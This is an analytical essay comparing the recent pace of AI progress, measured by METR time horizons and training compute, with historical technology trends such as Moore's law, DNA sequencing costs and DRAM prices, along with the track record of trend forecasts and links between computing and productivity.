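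The ranking isn't a complete list of fast technologies. Specialized computers for mining Bitcoin, for instance, also improved very quickly in their first years.

Choosing the best few years makes any series look faster. For sequencing, the halving time was 2.7 months in the year from October 2007, 4.9 months over the four years from July 2007, 7.6 months over eight years from the same month and 14 months over the whole record. METR's January 2026 estimates of AI's doubling time also depend on the period, ranging from 2.9 months for models since 2024 to 6.5 months for models since 2019. Some of AI's acceleration is probably real, but comparing AI since 2024 with chips since 1971 would exaggerate the difference either way.

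It is fairer to compare periods of similar length. Over about four years, sequencing and AI improved at nearly the same rate. Over seven or eight, AI's 6.5 months is somewhat faster than sequencing's 7.6 and nearly twice as fast as flash memory's 12. The AI record is too short for longer comparisons.

The sequencing run also has an end date that one can only choose in hindsight. By July 2011, the cost of sequencing a genome had fallen 850-fold in four years, with no clear sign of stopping. Another four years at that rate would have brought it down to $12 by July 2015, but the actual cost was $1,363.

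## Separating better technology from greater spending

The cost of sequencing a genome fell 850-fold in four years while the sequencing centers' budgets hardly changed. AI coding tools have recently improved about as fast, but their developers also greatly increased their spending, which an annual rate of improvement doesn't show.

### Time or experience

Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production instead of time. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. Suppose the costs of two products both fall 20% per doubling, as Irwin and Klenow estimated for DRAM. If the first product's cumulative output doubles every year, its cost halves in about three years. If the second's doubles every five years, its cost takes more than 15 years to halve. The first product improves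 five times as fast, though the makers of both learn equally well from experience.

In symbols, with x for cumulative production,

cost = a × x^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit and b is the strength of learning, about 0.32 for a 20% saving per doubling. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, then x is proportional to e^(gt), and

cost is proportional to e^(−bgt).

This is a steady percentage fall per year, the same pattern as Moore's law. Both laws therefore fit the data equally well when production grows exponentially, an observation Nagy and colleagues credit to Devendra Sahal. They make different predictions only when the growth rate of production changes. Falling prices may also cause production to grow, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

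### Eighteen times the researchers

The same argument can be made with research effort instead of production. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. It defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. A team of constant size that kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years would have constant productivity.

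In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have hired, even though some of it was spent on equipment. If firms hired less talented people as they grew, those people would count for less because they earn less.

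This measure of effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, halving about once a decade. A narrow measure of spending, which uses patents to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned semiconductors, gives an eightfold fall, and the broadest measure gives a 26-fold fall. For Intel alone the fall is 347-fold, but Intel was a young company in 1971, with only 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

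Bloom and colleagues count every doubling as the same amount of progress, whether it adds two thousand transistors or two billion, so productivity can fall by their measure even when each researcher adds more transistors. They acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They also suggest that productivity may have fallen so sharply because research grew so fast and used up the easier ideas sooner. If so, this effect should matter even more for AI, where inputs are growing much faster.

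### The same gain per doubling of effort

Training compute is growing about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 4.1-fold for notable models. At these rates, training compute doubles every five to six months. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or 11.5-fold a year. Growth in training compute thus seems to have slowed since then, while time horizons are growing faster than before.

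Spending has grown quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. The revenue that helps pay for this grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025 across the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the human workforce is growing at about its old rate.

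The table restates the yearly gains of chips and AI per doubling of effort.

| | Chips, 1971 to 2014 | AI, models since 2019 | AI, newest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What improved | Transistors per chip | Time horizon | Time horizon |
| Doublings per year | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What went in | Research effort | Training compute | Training compute |
| Doublings of input per year | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Gain per doubling of input | 5.2 doublings | 0.8 doublings | 1.4 doublings |

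At the newest rate, AI improves nearly seven times as fast per year as chips, but chips gained 3.6 times as much for each doubling of input. The other measures of chip research would give chips between 2.5 and 7.2 doublings per doubling of input, all above the figures for AI.

This comparison is rough because the inputs are different. Chip research effort mostly measures people and equipment, while training compute counts arithmetic operations, which also get cheaper every year. Using Anthropic's spending on computing instead of training compute gives 1.7 doublings of the horizon per doubling of spending, though some of that money pays for serving customers. A doubled time horizon and a doubled transistor count also aren't equal achievements. The calculation does show that AI's lead depends on measuring progress per year, but it can't show that chip engineers did better work than AI researchers.

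Moore's law may have lasted so long because research effort on chips grew by only about 7% a year, which an industry can keep up for decades. Spending that grew fourfold a year would go from $10 billion to more than $10 trillion in five years. AI developers can't keep increasing their inputs at the present rate for nearly as long as chip makers kept increasing theirs, so a trend that depends on those increases has to slow much sooner.

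### Holding ability fixed

Researchers can also separate technology from spending by choosing a level of ability and measuring how much computing it takes to train a model that reaches it. For its 2020 efficiency study, OpenAI chose the level of AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012. By 2019, developers could train a network to that level with 44 times less computing. Over those seven years, Moore's law would have made the same amount of computing 11 times cheaper. Multiplied together, the two gains would have cut the cost of training such a network about 480-fold, halving it roughly every nine months.

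Some tasks improved faster over shorter periods. The computing needed to match an earlier translation system fell 61-fold in three years. OpenAI warned that it had only a few data points on a few tasks, and that it counted only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. This measure also leaves out the first appearance of an ability, which OpenAI thought was generally the larger part of conceptual progress.

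Ho and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to hundreds of language models. Gundlach and colleagues report the resulting estimate that better methods reduced the computing needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 38% of the combined growth and more computing for 62%.

Whitfill (2025) argues that the estimate for methods may be about ten times too high. Newer models tend to be larger as well as better designed, so a statistical analysis can attribute gains from size to design.

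*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a faster rate. It uses the computing that went into Meta's Llama models to estimate how much training compute improves ability. Its main estimates are fivefold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 10, and fourfold, with an interval from 1 (no progress) to 10.

| Estimate | Ability held fixed | Fall in computing needed | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
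| OpenAI, 2012 to 2019 | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 44-fold | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | Predicting text | 22,000-fold | 9 months |
| The same with Whitfill's correction | Predicting text | about 2,200-fold | 12 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores across benchmarks | 4- to 5-fold a year | 5 to 6 months |

All four central estimates are faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law, which supports the view that AI methods have improved unusually fast. They are slower, though, than the most recent growth in time horizons. None of them measures coding alone, and the estimates in the last two rows depend heavily on how the researchers separate the effects of better methods from those of greater scale.

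### Gains that appear only at scale

Measuring efficiency at a fixed level of ability may not remove the effect of spending. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by removing improvements from a small language model and measuring how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference each. Together, the improvements reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9, far less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate savings.

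The missing gains seem to come mainly from the Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models are based. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. To predict text to a modest standard, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer. For a stricter standard it needed 29 times as much, and the researchers extrapolate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models.

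Better rules for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text also produced a gain that varied with scale. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a 3,360-fold efficiency gain, which leaves part of the original 22,000-fold figure unexplained. The Transformer and these budgeting rules account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If the Transformer's advantage keeps growing with scale, measured efficiency can rise every year without any new invention, as long as developers keep buying more computing power. A small laboratory with a fixed budget would see little of that gain. Better technology and greater spending would then be hard to separate even in principle, because the technology's benefit would grow with the amount spent on computing.

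The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so applying the result to the far larger models in commercial use requires a long extrapolation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, because its data weren't sufficient to test whether they vary.

### A one-time shift to reinforcement learning

The faster growth since 2024 could also come from a change in how developers divide their computing. Reinforcement learning initially used only a small share of training compute. If total compute grows fourfold a year while reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 50% over two years, compute for reinforcement learning grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning can soon grow only about as fast as the total.

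If this shift caused the acceleration, the acceleration has to end. Early in 2026, some forecasters expected time horizons to grow more slowly that year and to be doubling every seven months again by 2027.

There were already reasons to doubt that reinforcement learning was such a powerful cause. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt noted that developers had greatly scaled it up without any very large jumps. He had thought the arguments for expecting time horizons of about eight hours by then were reasonable, but GPT-5's was just over two hours.

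The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared in METR's fitted trend, where Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026. Comparing only models from 2026 is less conclusive. The best horizon rose from about 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November, a doubling every 7.7 months, which is much like the forecast. But METR changed its tasks between those measurements, and the February figure has a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Depending on the starting value within that interval, the result ranges from a doubling every 3.8 months to no growth. Data this uncertain could hide a recent slowdown, and the forecast also covers 2027.

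### Tools that help to build their successors

AI tools may also be speeding up their own development, as chips did. In the early 1970s engineers drew chip layouts largely by hand and cut the patterns into sheets of plastic film. Later, they used computers made from earlier chips to simulate circuits, place components and route wires. This software let them design chips with a billion transistors, which nobody could have laid out by hand.

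But this feedback didn't make Moore's law accelerate. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, and research productivity fell 18-fold despite better design tools. The work became harder at least as fast as the tools made it easier. So feedback doesn't always speed up growth. The precedent is imperfect, though, because design software automated particular steps, whereas AI agents can write code, run experiments and use the results to decide what to try next.

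By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each contributing eight times as many lines of code per day as before, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* also describes a test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code, according to Infobae's October 2026 report on a securities filing.

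Writing code faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because researchers also have to choose ideas and wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a claimed fourfold gain from Mythos was very unlikely to be literally true. A literal fourfold gain would help as much as letting every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.

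### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

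Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure in its forecasts.

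Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration, according to Cotra, who wasn't involved in the assessment. Anthropic told METR that the redacted material could help other developers. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

The public data allow other explanations. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may simply have benefited from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's pace of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once. If the second speedup had come on top of the first, the leading models would have improved four times as fast as they did before either one.

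One unusually large model may also be distorting the trend. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, with public models alone, one can argue that Mythos caused a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Adding unreleased models makes this much harder to argue. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

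The jump may have come from extra training compute. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Mythos may have used more than Anthropic's own trend would imply, in which case the gain could be temporary. But the paper's speculative estimate of 10^27 operations is close to the industry trend, and METR had access to Anthropic's actual figures when it ruled out faster compute growth.

### What a doubled pace would mean

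If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than that. Cotra explains that progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each had contributed half of earlier progress and compute growth stayed the same, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of the amount of researchers' work, so improving methods three times as fast requires nine times as much work.

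Cotra's range for this stage is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, as Bloom and colleagues found with chips. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, surprisingly close to her figure. But the calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps give about 3.2 times as much work before the final adjustment.

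Whether such gains will keep compounding is a separate question. Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though the details are redacted.

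In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI seems closer to automating AI research than he had thought. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating without faster growth in computing. The doubled pace is evidence that a shortage of computing for experiments would not cancel most of the benefit of extra labor, but such a shortage could still become a serious limit later. He adds that if the best new methods work only at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, progress might be much slower without larger training runs, even if researchers work very fast.

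## Projecting a trend and estimating the error

Lifland and colleagues' forecasts for 2027, like most forecasts about AI, rely heavily on extending recent rates of progress. The chip industry has made such forecasts since 1965, long enough for us to see which ones came true.

### How the chip forecasts turned out

Moore's 1965 forecast required ten doublings in ten years, from about 64 components on a chip to 65,000. The industry managed nine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*. Nine doublings give about 33,000 components, half his forecast, but the doubling time was about 13 months, close to the 12 he forecast. Moore had called the rate "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term.

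Moore's second forecast, made in 1975, did about as well. He expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by 1980, and chips to have several million components within ten years. The one-megabit DRAM of 1986 had a transistor and a capacitor for each of its million bits, so it had about two million components, slightly fewer and slightly later than he had forecast. This forecast is more impressive than the first because it included a change in the trend. Moore predicted the slowdown by splitting past growth into its causes and noticing that one of them was nearly exhausted. He couldn't have predicted it by fitting a curve, because the data still showed a doubling every year.

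Later forecasts came true partly because the industry worked to meet them. In 1992 the American chip industry began to draw up a shared roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade and ended with the 2015 edition. It set out how fine the lines on a chip should be in each year, up to 15 years ahead, and what equipment that would take. A maker of lithography machines could see what its customers would want and when, and a chip maker could assume that its rivals would keep to the schedule. The abstract of a 2006 reprint of Moore's first article calls his law "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The industry's good forecasting record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that technology is predictable.

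Coordination didn't help with clock speed. In 2000, when its fastest processors ran at about 1.5 gigahertz, Intel expected to reach 10 gigahertz by about 2011. The 2001 edition of the roadmap projected that clock speeds would pass 11 gigahertz in 2010. Intel had already allowed for a marked slowdown. At the rate of the late 1990s, a doubling every 28 months, processors would have reached 10 gigahertz in 2007. But the heat became unmanageable, and in 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz version of its Pentium 4. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop processor could reach 6.2 gigahertz only in short bursts.

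People have also often announced the end of Moore's law too early. In 1999 the Intel engineer Paul Packan warned in the journal *Science* that the industry had no known solutions to several problems with transistors smaller than 100 nanometers. Such transistors were on sale within about five years. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in September 2022 that Moore's law was dead, and 18 months later Nvidia announced Blackwell, with 2.6 times as many transistors per package as its predecessor. But Huang was talking about cost, and he had a better case there, because the cost of a transistor was by then falling much more slowly than in the 1990s. Anyone forecasting that a trend will end or continue therefore has to specify the measure, such as transistor count or cost.

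### Treating progress as a random walk

To measure how far off a typical forecast is, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from every possible date in the past, using the data available then, and compared them with what happened. They started with cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of data.

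They assume that the logarithm of the cost, y, changes every year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

The fixed amount μ is called the drift, and K is the typical size of a shock. This model is a random walk with drift. Each forecast starts from the current cost, so shocks accumulate. By contrast, a forecaster who fits a straight line to the data expects the cost to return to the line after a bad year, so the shock has no lasting effect.

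To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it from the latest value. The expected squared error τ years ahead, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the second bracket, τ, comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The other term, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the drift. An error in the drift has a larger effect the further ahead one looks, and a longer record makes that error smaller. The fraction at the front accounts for estimating K from the same few years. The table gives the square root of the result, which is the typical error as a multiple of K.

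| Years of past changes (m) | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

By this standard, Moore was somewhat lucky in 1965. He used five years of changes to forecast about ten years ahead. If component counts were as volatile as transistor prices later were, with a K of 0.24, his typical error would have been 1.9 on the logarithmic scale, or about a factor of six, but he missed by a factor of two.

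The real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks add up faster than independent shocks would. When Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. Longer records also gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 years, the longest they tested on a reasonable number of technologies. If rates of progress had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse, so most of these technologies probably improved at fairly steady rates. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly less than predicted.

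Technologies that improve faster are harder to predict because their shocks tend to be larger. Across the 53 technologies, the size of a typical shock (K) is roughly three quarters of an average year's progress (the drift). For DNA sequencing the two were almost equal, at 0.83 and 0.84.

DRAM shows how wide the resulting bands can be. Suppose that in January 2010, when a gigabyte cost $19, someone with 40 years of data had forecast the price for November 2022. With Farmer and Lafond's values for DRAM, a drift of −0.45 and a K of 0.38, the central forecast would have been about 6 cents. The actual price was $2.15, 36 times as much. A 95% band calculated with independent shocks would have gone up to only about $1.40. With the correction, the band would have included the actual price, but it would have run from a tenth of a cent to about $4, too wide to be much help in planning memory purchases.

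Still, a wide forecast range with a known error rate may be more useful than a confident guess. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

### Whether production data help

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested Wright's law on 51 of the same technologies and found that it forecast only slightly better than a simple trend over time, although it uses data on production as well as cost. The test also supplied the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

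The two methods give such similar results because cumulative production usually grows smoothly. For example, the growth rate of DRAM output typically varied by 0.25 from year to year on the logarithmic scale, but that of cumulative production varied by only 0.13. To separate the effects of experience and time, a forecaster needs periods when experience grew quickly and periods when it grew slowly, and few of these technologies had both.

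Wright's law is more useful once production departs from its past trend, provided that experience causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this. The same reasoning applies to AI and its inputs. At the most recent rate, the time horizon doubles about 1.4 times for each doubling of training compute. If that ratio held and training compute slowed to doubling once a year, the horizon would double every 8.6 months. A forecast based on time alone would still put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

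### One more year of AI progress

The table extends the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, at the newest rate and at METR's original rate.

| Doubling time | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 270 hours (7 working weeks) | 2,700 hours (16 working months) |
| 7 months | 90 hours (2 working weeks) | 290 hours (7 working weeks) |

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives only a rough idea of the error, because they studied costs and none of their technologies improved as fast as AI time horizons have. A seven-month doubling time is a drift of 1.19 a year. If K is about three quarters of that, as it was for other technologies, then with seven years of data the typical error one year ahead is a factor of 3.3. The projection of 90 hours becomes a range from 27 to 300 hours, which includes no progress and the projection at the faster rate.

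That range is probably too wide, because METR's data points have stayed quite close to their trend line. Transistor prices were steadier than most, with a K of about half the drift. If AI progress is equally steady, the range narrows to about 40 to 190 hours, and the faster projection lies outside it.

Testing more models wouldn't narrow the range much. In a random walk, the estimate of the drift depends only on the first and last values, because the individual changes add up to the difference between the two. More models would improve the estimate of K, but only more years of data can greatly improve the estimate of the drift.

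A bigger problem is that the formula assumes a constant drift, while AI seems to have sped up in about 2024. Using only the models since 2023 avoids this but leaves about three years of data. The formula divides by zero when m is 3, so three yearly changes are too few to estimate both the rate of improvement and how much it varies. A forecaster therefore has to choose between seven years of data that mix two rates and three years that might reflect a temporary burst.

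The starting value is uncertain too. According to METR (2026), adding more long tasks in January 2026 lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. If the 27-hour starting value were wrong by a factor of 2.3, every projection from it would be wrong by the same factor. At the newest rate, that would move the date of any milestone by about four months.

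### How forecasts of AI have done

A few forecasts of time horizons are now old enough to check. The first three rows below use each forecast's doubling time to project the trend to 20 November 2026, when METR published the 27-hour result.

| Forecast | Starting point | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, long-run trend (207 days) | o3, April 2025 | 13 hours |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2024 trend (143 days) | o3, April 2025 | 31 hours |
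| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 (170 days) | GPT-5, August 2025 | 16 or 24 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | | 24 hours by the end of 2026 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | | over 100 hours by the end of 2026 |

METR's long-run trend was too slow by about half, while its faster alternative was close to correct. Kwa and colleagues used the long-run trend to estimate when AI would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often become useful after about that long. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide, but on the faster trend the most likely year was 2027. They had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven leading models. A month is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours, so AI would reach it in September 2027 at the newest rate and in mid-2028 at the original one. Even the later date is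 a year before their central estimate. However, their interval covered only noise in the data. They said most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work.

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt lowered his expectations because GPT-5 had fallen well short of the eight hours he had thought possible. He suspected that the faster growth in 2025 came from a one-time jump with o3, so he forecast a doubling every 170 days for the next two years. He also cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

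Whether his doubling time of 170 days was too slow depends on which GPT-5 score he starts from. With GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes, his forecast gives 16 hours for November 2026, well below the 27 hours METR measured. But METR raised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes when it changed its tasks in January, and from there the same forecast gives 24 hours, close to METR's result. METR changed its tasks again before November, so both comparisons use scores from different sets of tasks.

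On 14 January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative and guessed that the end-of-year figure would be over 100 hours.

So far her first forecast looks better than her correction. Public models passed 24 hours before the end of the year, but their 27 hours is well inside her original range. To reach 100 hours by 31 December, they would need almost two more doublings in six weeks. Her March guess concerned tasks like those in METR's earlier set, so the new, harder tasks don't test it exactly. Still, she was reacting to a single model with a very uncertain horizon. METR's David Rein had warned about these results, "When we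 say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", as the newsletter Understanding AI reported.

The boldest forecast came from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its curve rises faster than an exponential because each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the last, all the doublings together take 4/0.15 months, or a little over two years, after which the horizon is infinite. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to do everything people can would technically have an infinite horizon, so this result isn't necessarily absurd. But at first such a curve looks much like an ordinary exponential. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies of trend extrapolation, points out that a forecast's success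 depends on choosing a suitable curve and that no method is generally accepted as the best.

*AI 2027* projected that time horizons would grow faster than they have. Naam calculates that its curve for 80% success is 111 times as high as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 114 times as high as Google's. The curve is about three times as high even as his estimates from benchmark scores, a gap equal to five or six months of progress at the newest rate.

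AI may be speeding up its own development sooner than the scenario *AI 2027* predicted. Lifland and colleagues, several of whom wrote the scenario, calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that this effect is five months ahead of it. The result surprised them. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. If METR's estimate is right, the model's error bands were probably too narrow, even for a forecast less than three months ahead.

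### What came before earlier trends ended

In several cases, engineers could see a physical limit approaching, as Moore did in 1975. Processors got hotter for years before their clock speeds stopped rising, and the number of electrons each flash cell could store was getting too small. Each limit affected one source of progress, so how much the overall trend slowed depended on whether engineers could improve something else. Flash makers eventually did so by stacking cells, but the makers of fast single-core processors never found a replacement.

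One part of a trend can therefore slow long before the whole does. After the growth of DRAM capacity slowed, other savings kept the price of memory falling at its old rate for almost two decades. A forecaster who expected both to slow together would have been right that the fall in price would slow, but far too early.

Missed dates were a more reliable sign of a slowdown, but they came later, after it had already begun. Samsung failed to announce a larger flash chip in 2008. Intel planned to introduce its 10-nanometer process in 2016 but didn't make such chips in large numbers until 2019.

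DNA sequencing gave no comparable warning before its fast run ended in 2011.

For AI, the closest equivalent to a cause running out would be slower growth in training compute, which ryan_greenblatt expected to begin around 2029. Better methods might make up for it for a while, as other savings did in DRAM. A slowdown may also be hard to recognize, because progress can look slower than it is when there are too few long, difficult tasks to measure it. METR's staff, who had access to internal data, found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic. This is some evidence against a slowdown, but there was no obvious bottleneck in sequencing costs in July 2011 either.

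## What a fast trend changed in practice

Moore's 1965 forecast of the number of components on a chip was off by only a factor of two after ten years. In the same article he predicted home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment, but gave no dates for them. Home computers began to sell in large numbers in 1977, and mobile phones became common in the 1990s. Moore later recalled that an engineer had suggested Intel build a home computer some years before Apple existed. The only use the engineer could offer was storing recipes, and Intel didn't build it.

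Component counts also couldn't tell anyone when computers would make workers more productive, or when machines would think as well as people.

### Computers and the productivity statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity here means output per hour of work. The table gives its approximate growth rates for American businesses outside farming, next to the number of times transistor counts doubled at Moore's two-year rate.

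| Period | Productivity growth per year | Time to double at that rate | Doublings of transistors per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1973 | 2.8% | 25 years | mostly before microprocessors |
| 1973 to 1995 | 1.5% | 47 years | 11 |
| 1995 to 2004 | 3% | 23 years | 4 to 5 |
| 2004 to 2019 | 1.5% | 47 years | 7 to 8 |

One explanation for the slow years is that businesses still owned few computers. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated in 1994 that computers made up only about 2% of business capital, too little to change the national figures much, however fast the machines improved.

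Companies also had to reorganise before they could benefit from a new technology. In 1990, the historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors. Factories first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build on one floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Productivity in American factories surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations opened.

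A third explanation is that the statistics left out much of what computers improved, such as the convenience of cash machines. They surely left out some of it, but to explain the whole pattern, the measurement errors would have had to get much worse around 1973, shrink around 1995 and grow again around 2004.

The revival of the late 1990s fits the first two explanations better. By then companies owned far more computers and had had time to change how they worked, and chips were improving at their fastest rate. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites studies that credit information technology with nearly all the late-1990s gains that more labor and capital couldn't explain. Other studies credit it with more than a third of all productivity growth since 1974. Yet the revival ended after about nine years, while the number of transistors on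 a chip kept doubling, so anyone who expected the link seen from 1995 to 2004 to last would have been wrong within a few years.

### Exponential computing and steady results

Thompson and colleagues also measured how computing power affected performance on particular tasks. Using records from five fields, they found that performance improved by roughly the same amount each time computing power grew by the same factor.

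| Field | What improved | Gain from 10 times the computing | Gain from doubling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 73 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 74 points |
| Weather | Accuracy of three-day forecasts | a third of a degree | a tenth of a degree |
| Protein folding | Match with the real molecule, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 2 points |
| Oil exploration at BP | Share of wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points |

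Chess shows how exponential growth in computing can produce only linear gains in performance. A program looks ahead through possible moves and judges the positions they lead to. If each player has ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead means judging 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means judging a million. Each extra move requires ten times as much computing. From 1957 to 2019, the computing that chess programs used grew by 38% a year, doubling about every 26 months, and their ratings rose by about 38 points a year.

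The choice of unit matters here too. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. A player rated 242 points above an opponent is expected to win about 80% of the points in a match, or four for every one lost. Degrees of temperature and successful oil wells are not logarithmic units, so weather forecasting and oil exploration are better evidence that exponential growth in computing power brought only steady gains.

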